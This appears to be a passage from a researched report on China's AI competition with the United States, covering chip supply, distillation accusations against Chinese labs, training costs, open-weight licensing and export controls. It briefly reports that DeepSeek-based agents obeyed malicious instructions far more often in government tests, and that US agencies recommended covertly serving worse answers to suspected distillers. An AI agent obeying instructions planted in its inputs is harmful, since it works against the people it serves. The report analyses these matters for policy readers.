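DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent. It then went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek had made its models run considerably faster on the Ascend 950DT, but still relied on Nvidia chips to train large models.

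Chinese chips have handled some training of DeepSeek V4. The technical paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system, updating all of their weights. This is harder than running the models, but it starts from weights that DeepSeek had already produced. These accounts support the claim that Chinese companies can run and adapt V4 without Nvidia. None of them shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips, so they don't establish that Chinese companies could have built the model without Nvidia.

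Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already support very large training runs, though perhaps at a higher cost and with more interruptions than Nvidia's.

DeepSeek is preparing to use many more Huawei chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Together they would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 40 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The installation would use half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek is also reportedly helping Huawei design future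 chips, which could make them better suited to training.

### What a shortage does to a lab

Huawei's Xu said the company had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because demand in China already exceeded what it could supply. Moonshot's decision to stop accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 is weaker evidence of a national chip shortage, because a rush of new customers can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips.

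A chip shortage affects a lab long before it starts training its next big model. Researchers first test ideas about data, model design and training methods in many smaller runs, and most of the ideas fail. A lab with fewer chips has to test fewer ideas or use even smaller runs, which give less reliable results. Qian thinks this also makes it harder for Chinese labs to recruit researchers working in the United States, where they have more freedom to experiment. Post-training needs many chips too, because the model has to attempt large numbers of tasks.

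If a model becomes popular, a developer that is short of chips has to give up some research, slow the service down or turn people away. If it turns people away, it loses revenue and the chance to learn from how they use the model. Releasing the model openly eases this problem because other companies can run it on their own chips.

### The electricity argument

Some people expect electricity to decide the competition in China's favour. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, data centres need a lot of it, and cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a handicap.

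Qian's main reply is that electricity can't replace the chips and memory China lacks. She also says that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. These points are weaker, because a country can have plenty of power for data centres even if industry uses most of its electricity.

A rough calculation supports her. At Horinger's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so these chips would need less than 0.2 percent of its electricity. China could power many times more chips than it can make or buy. Its surplus electricity would become a real advantage only if chips became plentiful there, or if American developers had chips they couldn't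 power.

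## Distillation, published research and efficient training

A lab that follows the leaders needs less computing power than they do. It can train on a stronger model's answers, adopt methods that others have published, and skip experiments that other labs have already found to fail. These savings help explain how Chinese labs have stayed within several months of the frontier with far fewer chips, but they are much less likely to help a lab overtake the leaders.

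A lab that reaches a given level of performance later than the leader needs less compute to do so, even if it never uses another model's answers. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab six months behind the leader needs about 59 percent of the compute the leader used to reach the same level (2^(−6/8)). But the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so Chinese labs need other savings too.

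### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives a strong model (the teacher) many questions or tasks and trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and software adjusts its weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful, because the student also learns how to reach the result.

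The main alternative is reinforcement learning, post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It takes a lot of compute, since most attempts at a hard task fail. DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its paper on R1, using an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. A second copy, trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, solved 73 percent. R1 itself, about 20 times as large, solved 80 percent.

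Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train other models on its answers. Anthropic forbids customers to build competing models from Claude's answers, and doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It calls covert, large-scale extraction without permission "illicit distillation", though the training technique is the same as in permitted distillation.

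### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three Chinese labs together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at skills such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Anthropic describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest it has measured.

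| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

Anthropic says it identified the first three labs from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. But its account is detailed, and OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

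In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation could let foreign developers release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If he is right about the chips, they, rather than distillation, would explain part of K3's success.

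The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the most detailed official accusation in an advisory issued on 8 September. It names six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, they don't claim that it directed them.

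Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. In SecureWorld's summary, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the allegation is that DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the oldest Claude model on the agencies' list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August. Apart from some versions of GPT-4, the listed models could have helped only with later updates of V3 and R1.

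Kimi K3's answers provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, The Insider reports. However, a model can learn to do this from Claude conversations on the public web. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One case involved almost 300,000 requests, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

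### The Chinese replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day and described distillation as a normal industry practice, according to a translation of its statement in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard because American companies have reported distilling Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Nvidia, for example, did train some of its Nemotron models on answers from R1, but R1's licence permits this, while Anthropic's terms forbid it.

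Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked the accusation about Kimi K3 in July. He wrote that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Xian is right that Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, since pre-training such a large model takes much longer. But a lab can run a late stage of post-training in days, and the agencies also allege that Moonshot distilled 17 other American models.

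DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers in its pre-training data, but that some web pages it collected contained many of them. This leaves open what it did in post-training, where distillation is most useful.

Shen also cites AI experts who object to the charge of intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their objection to the word "theft" is reasonable, but a lab can still break a contract or commit fraud to get that output.

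### How much of the progress distillation explains

Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The direct test would be to compare the same model trained with and without the American models' answers, but a Chinese lab would have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic has run its own distillation experiments and reports large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. Anthropic doesn't say how much of a Chinese model's performance came from Claude.

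Distillation probably matters mainly in post-training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, almost 50 times as many. But Alibaba's exchanges outnumber the examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment by nearly 190 to one. A lab could hardly pre-train a large model on that much data, but it could use it to teach a pre-trained model a great deal.

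The amount of distillation is a poor guide to which lab does best or how quickly Chinese labs catch up. Anthropic counted almost 90 times as many exchanges from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet MiniMax made none of the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026. Alibaba's campaign alone was about nine times as large as the three that Anthropic reported in February, but the average Chinese lag shrank only from about seven months to six. Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, and it can't count the exchanges it misses or those with other companies' models.

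Kimi K3's strengths are better evidence for Anthropic's claim. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted coding, vision and agent tasks, and K3 is strongest at these tasks. It is much weaker at hacking, where American developers restrict what their models will answer. But any lab would put most of its effort into coding and agents, because customers pay for them and software can check the results.

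Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation is not the major factor. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3, but beats K3 on many benchmarks. Z.ai built it from the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. Lambert points out that a lab can't distil the software for running this training at scale or the skill of combining many kinds of task. Like scaling01, he thinks that longer testing in American labs makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days.

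But reinforcement learning can also depend on a stronger model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and that Alibaba used it to help build training tasks. The American agencies accuse Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation probably shortens Chinese labs' lag, especially in coding and agent work, but they need to be good at training models to benefit from it.

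### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

There is a mathematical reason to expect a distilled model to stay behind its teacher. Training reduces the student's average prediction error on the teacher's answers, which has two parts:

average error = unpredictability of the teacher + difference between student and teacher

Training can't change the first part. The second part (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the student gives every answer with the same probability as the teacher. The best possible student therefore copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

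A developer can get better results by training the student only on the teacher's correct answers. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. When software can check the solutions, the developer can train the student on a correct one for almost every problem, and the student may become more reliable than the teacher. The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths.

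Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the reward depends on whether the model's attempt works. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. Similarly, DeepSeek reported that its distilled models improved further with reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how far this goes in language models. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when both had hundreds of attempts. Distillation did let models find solutions they couldn't find before. This suggests that reinforcement learning at the time mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Labs have since used far more compute for it,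 so this may no longer be true. American labs can also use reinforcement learning, and they have more chips.

### The defences of autumn 2026

American developers have been trying to detect distillation and block the accounts behind it. In the September advisory, the agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that this would also harm ordinary customers whom a company wrongly suspects. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Tom Uren (2026) doubted that the government's earlier plan would frighten Chinese labs.

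There is little evidence yet that the defences have slowed anyone. The best evidence is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source attributed partly to these defences. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists both the distillation crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs. The rule on rented chips took effect the same autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any later delay.

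Even effective defences against distillation would take time to affect Chinese labs' models. The labs can keep training on answers they have already collected, and can use the best Chinese open models as teachers in place of American ones.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's low training cost is the best-known example of Chinese efficiency. The company reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

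2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

With 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days. DeepSeek stated in the same paper that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the servers of DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had cost about $1.6 billion. According to SecureWorld, the American agencies call the $5.6 million misleading because it excludes data from distillation. However, most of the models they list didn't exist when DeepSeek trained V3.

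The figure is still impressively low for a single training run. Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours on the faster H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, about 11 times as many as V3 took, and V3 matched or beat that model on most benchmarks.

Much of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A common rule of thumb gives the compute for training:

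compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many. That would probably have produced a better model, so the saving compared with an equally good model is smaller. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of slower 16-bit ones.

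Sparse attention saves compute on long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. A text of 128,000 tokens requires about 8.2 billion comparisons in each pass through the attention mechanism. In the version DeepSeek released in September 2025, a small, lightweight component first scans the earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 most relevant for each token. That leaves about 260 million full comparisons, 31 times fewer, although the scan also takes some compute. The method is especially useful for agents, which often have to refer back to long records of their work.

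V3's cost is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier model in 2026. DeepSeek used only about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2 percent, for post-training, which is now the largest part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Efficient methods reduce the compute needed for each attempt at a task, but a lab with more chips can still run more attempts.

### Shared methods, data and researchers

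Many of the methods that Chinese labs use began in the United States. Google researchers published the modern form of mixture-of-experts in 2017. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, released Muon, a faster way of adjusting a model's weights, in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large models, found that it needed about half the compute of the usual method, and published the details.

Leading American labs now reveal less about how they train their models, but other labs can still learn what is possible from their products. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and said only that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a working method for training such a model.

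American chip controls may have pushed Chinese researchers towards such savings. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards topics such as model compression and cheaper inference. The study can't show that the controls caused the shift, because demand for cheap models was growing at the same time.

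Interconnects reports that American data companies sell reinforcement learning environments to Chinese labs. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a way to score the results. If labs in both countries buy the same environments, Chinese models can learn some of the same skills as American ones without training on an American model's answers. Lambert relies partly on rumours, though, and is very unsure how large this trade is.

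Chinese labs have been less successful at bringing researchers home. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. That is a clear American advantage, but the study excludes people who never went abroad. A study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked only in China. Chinese labs can therefore grow without many returning emigrants, as long as universities such as Tsinghua keep producing good graduates.

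### Following and overtaking

Chinese labs can probably keep the lag short in this way as long as American companies sell access to their best models. To overtake American labs, they would need discoveries that those labs lack, and they would have to exploit them before the Americans learned of them. Chinese labs have made some original advances, including DeepSeek's sparse attention, but they publish most of them, so American labs can adopt them and run them on more chips.

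American companies could also make it harder for Chinese labs to keep up by keeping their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. If more frontier models stay in-house, Chinese labs will be distilling older models, and they could fall further behind even if their own research is as good as before.

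## Open release and low prices as a route to users

A model that is a few months behind the best can still win customers if it is cheap and easy to get. The third premise, that open release and low prices win users worldwide, depends on this. Chinese labs have so far attracted many software developers this way, but far fewer chatbot users and large Western companies. The labs have also earned little money from this approach, and in 2026 several attached conditions to their best models or kept them closed.

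### Why a lab gives its model away

An unknown company gets noticed quickly if anyone can download its model. Luong argues that this helps new labs attract researchers, investors and customers. One of her examples is MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its share price doubled on the first day, though its consumer apps may also have attracted investors.

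A lab also benefits when others improve its model. ByteDance, for instance, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe videos and published the result. Alibaba can learn from such adaptations, and some of the developers who make them will rent its cloud computers to run Qwen.

Some customers would never send their data to a company in China. If a Chinese model's weights are public, these customers can run it on their own machines or pay an American company to host it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness has won Chinese labs trust and recognition abroad but cost them revenue.

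Free models also limit what competitors can charge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a fear that good open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins. A lab with a slightly weaker model gives up less revenue by releasing it than OpenAI would by releasing its own, because the lab couldn't have charged as much.

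Luong says the Chinese state benefits in other ways, through less dependence on foreign software and faster adoption of AI across the economy. Beijing subsidises the use of Chinese models to encourage this. China can also offer open models to other countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping attended the city's annual AI conference for the first time, and The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that he pledged to support open-source models and provide AI as an "international public good".

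Beijing gets these benefits whether or not Moonshot makes a profit, but Moonshot eventually has to pay for its next model. The state and the labs may therefore come to disagree about how much to give away.

### How many people use Chinese models

Alibaba claims more than a billion downloads for Qwen, but downloads are a poor measure of users. A company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same file every time it runs. Luong found that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025 were Chinese. ByteDance's video-captioning model, which few chatbot users have heard of, ranked first.

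The number of adapted versions is more informative, since making one takes some work. But the count for Qwen includes compressed copies and mixtures of existing models, which take little effort, and leaves out versions that companies keep private. It also counts a minor experiment the same as a national project. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on a Chinese model, Qwen.

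OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, publishes each model's share of the tokens it processes. Chinese models do very well there. Gul reports that Xiaomi's MiMo models reached nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of their first release, and that a model from the delivery company Meituan entered the top three in its first month. These rapid rises show how easily OpenRouter's users switch models, so a high share may not last.

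OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. Companies that use Claude or GPT models usually buy access from the developer or a large cloud provider. Much of the traffic to open models bypasses OpenRouter too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers handled at the end of March. Some of those tokens come from non-Chinese models, and a token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from a frontier model.

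Evidence about companies is thinner and conflicting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, roughly estimated that 80 percent of American start-ups that use open models build on Chinese ones. He put start-ups that use open models at 20 to 30 percent of the total, which would make the share of all start-ups 16 to 24 percent. Luong applies the 80 percent figure to all American start-ups, but Casado later clarified its scope. Chinese models seem to be much less common among larger companies. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that Chinese open models accounted for about 1 percent of companies' use of language models. That share has probably risen since, because the survey came before the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

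The main evidence on use by country is website traffic. Geo.tv (2026), a Pakistani news site, reports that RAND found the Chinese share of visits to language models across 135 countries rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The gains were largest in developing countries and in those with close ties to Beijing. RAND's figures put the Chinese share at 7 percent by August 2025. If the two sets of figures are comparable, more than half of the gain had disappeared within months.

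Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had about 56 percent of the chatbot market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia in late 2025. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in either country, so DeepSeek faced less competition there. Traffic figures exclude Chinese models inside other companies' products, so someone in Tokyo who uses Rakuten's DeepSeek-based model isn't counted as a DeepSeek user.

### What the same task costs

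Developers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, so they make a fair pair. Kimi K2.5 cost $0.60 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. For a task in which each model reads 750,000 tokens and writes 250,000, the costs are:

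Kimi K2.5: 0.75 × $0.60 + 0.25 × $3 = $1.20
GPT-5.2: 0.75 × $1.75 + 0.25 × $14 ≈ $4.81

Kimi K2.5 costs a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 if both use the same number of tokens. If Kimi needs twice as many, the task costs $2.40, half as much as with GPT-5.2. The costs would be equal if it needed four times as many.

Prices have since changed. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi gives June list prices of $1.40 and $4.40 for that model, so the same task costs $2.15. American frontier models were also more expensive by then, and Geo.tv puts the cost of GLM-5.2 at roughly a sixth of theirs. But thezvi calls GLM-5.2 very "token hungry". If it uses twice as many tokens as its American competitors, it costs about a third as much.

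Developers also charge less for text a model has recently processed, which matters for AI agents because they reread the same files many times. Such text costs $0.26 per million tokens with GLM-5.2 and $0.175 with GPT-5.2, so on a long task with a lot of rereading, the Chinese model's price advantage could be much smaller than the gap in headline prices.

Chinese labs now advertise lower token use as well as lower prices. Alibaba charged foreign customers $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max in August (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 and $4.50. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports Alibaba's claim that the new model uses 35 percent fewer tokens and costs about 60 percent less per task. The lower price and token use would together cut the cost per task by about 51 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.65). The rest of the claimed saving may come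 from discounts or different settings, and nobody outside Alibaba has verified the claim.

A large model is expensive to run even when the download is free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and holding them in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100s. Few small companies own that many, so most have to pay Moonshot or another host to run the model.

### What holds adoption back

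Security worries have limited the use of Chinese models in American companies, especially in banking and cybersecurity. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Geo.tv that some Western customers may refuse a Chinese model whatever its price or performance. A company that runs the weights itself, or on an American cloud, doesn't have to send data to China, but this doesn't fix weaknesses in the model itself. In American government tests in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models.

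Government bans have mostly applied to DeepSeek's app and online service. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app in January 2025, and Taiwan, Australia and several American states barred it from government devices soon after. These measures don't prevent a private company from running the weights. A ban on the models themselves would have a larger effect, and policymakers in Washington were debating one in 2026.

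Chinese models may also avoid or distort subjects that are sensitive in China. This hardly matters to a programmer, but it does to a news service or a school. Developers can retrain an open model to answer more freely, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in early 2025, but making sure they have found every subject on which the model is biased is harder.

Large companies are slow to change suppliers. Tiezhen Wang, who used to lead Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific work, estimates that moving or upgrading a company's AI system takes several months. He thinks GLM-5.2 has made switching easier because it works well without complicated adjustments. But thezvi argues that it is hard to find a use for GLM-5.2, since cheaper open models can do the easy work and customers with difficult work usually want the best model. GLM-5.2 also can't process images.

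Customers who want open weights can also choose models from outside China. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025, and Google, Nvidia and the French company Mistral publish others. But thezvi thought the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model from any country in June.

American policy has pushed some customers toward Chinese models. Experts told Geo.tv that the temporary curbs on Anthropic's models in June 2026 increased demand for GLM-5.2. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, expects companies to send some tasks to Chinese models and keep using OpenAI or Anthropic for the rest. That seems more likely than a sudden switch of supplier, and it would give Chinese labs many customers who could easily leave.

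### Revenue and losses

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, or about $100 million, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Almost three-quarters came from installing models on customers' own computers, and the rest from its cloud service. Companies will evidently pay for installation and support even when the weights are free. But in the first half of 2025, Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million.

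MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of that year, though much of the loss came from the accounting treatment of its preferred shares. Alibaba can fund its models from its other businesses, but Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Alibaba's quarterly earnings fell as it invested heavily in AI.

Revenue is now growing quickly. Z.ai raised the price of its cloud service by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still rose by 400 percent. By August its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $1 billion, according to Interconnects. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so in a fast-growing company it is well above actual yearly revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in the same month. OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

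American labs have run large losses too, so losses alone don't make the Chinese approach unsustainable. Chinese labs' lower revenue matters more, because it limits how much they can spend on their next models without new investors. Adoption of their open models does little to raise that revenue, since a lab earns almost nothing when another company hosts its model (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Goldman Sachs expected labs to start charging cloud companies for hosting, which it calls "paid weights".

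### New conditions on open models

Several labs had already begun to write such charges into their licences. Huxiu compared the terms of the main models released between April and August 2026:

| Model | Who needs the developer's permission |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 (April) | Anyone who uses it commercially |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | Companies whose product built on it earns over $20 million a year |
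| Kimi K3 (July) | Companies that sell access to AI models and have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Companies that sell access to AI models or office and coding assistants and have total revenue above $50 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | Nobody |

MiniMax relaxed its licence terms within two months of releasing M2.7, after developers complained. Kimi K3's licence is aimed at large cloud companies. A start-up with $19 million in revenue can sell access to K3 without an agreement, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before it earns anything from the model. Businesses that use K3 only internally are exempt.

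These terms affect few independent hosts in China. SiliconFlow, the largest, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The terms matter more abroad, because American cloud companies serve many of the customers who don't trust a Chinese service. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and reportedly wants up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August. At 30 percent, the hosts would have to sell $3.3 billion of K3 services a year for Moonshot to earn $1 billion. To keep its own income per token, a host would have to raise its price by 43 percent (1 / 0.7). A model that now costs a quarter as much as its American competitor would then still cost only just over a third as much.

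Software companies have tried similar restrictions with mixed results. When Elastic changed the licence of its search software in 2021 to stop cloud companies from selling it freely, Amazon developed its own version from the last unrestricted release. Hosts that dislike Moonshot's terms have the easier option of offering DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models instead. Moonshot can charge a lot only while K3 is clearly better than the free alternatives.

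On 13 August, DeepSeek released new V4 Pro weights without restrictions and raised its own peak-hour price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens (about $0.85 to $3.80). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that other companies hosting its models couldn't match DeepSeek's costs. The higher price makes it easier for them to compete, so it will test his claim.

### Closed flagships and export licences

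Labs can also earn money by selling access before they publish the weights, and even a short delay is valuable because models go out of date within months. Alibaba offered Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service a week before the weights were due, and Z.ai planned a delay of about two weeks for GLM-5.3.

A lab that releases models quickly also loses less by giving each one away, because it expects to replace it soon. Lambert thinks Z.ai releases its models within days, and points out that high benchmark scores directly affect its share price, which is another reason to publish quickly. He also suggests that faster release could become a larger advantage if labs learn to improve their models with data from users. But an open lab would get only part of that benefit, because it doesn't see what people do with its model on other companies' computers.

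Alibaba went further on 16 November and released Qwen4-Max without its weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). This was partly a return to earlier practice, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It still publishes smaller models, and on 4 December it released the weights of a Qwen4 model designed to run on users' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The small models keep developers familiar with Qwen, and customers who want the best version have to pay Alibaba.

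The decision may not have been purely commercial. On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three thresholds: training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. No Chinese model was known to have reached the compute threshold, but Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, limited to models trained on data that China considers important for national security or the economy.

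China's proposed AI export controls are less severe than they first appear. They exempt technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites and paid services. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, without actually doing so.

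Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, as a closed model the day after the public consultation ended. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect this decision with Beijing's concern about hacking, but Alibaba also had good commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. It plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would far exceed the proposed threshold. Foreign developers will probably continue to get free Chinese models, but more of these may be small models or older versions of the best ones.

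## Whether wide use gives power

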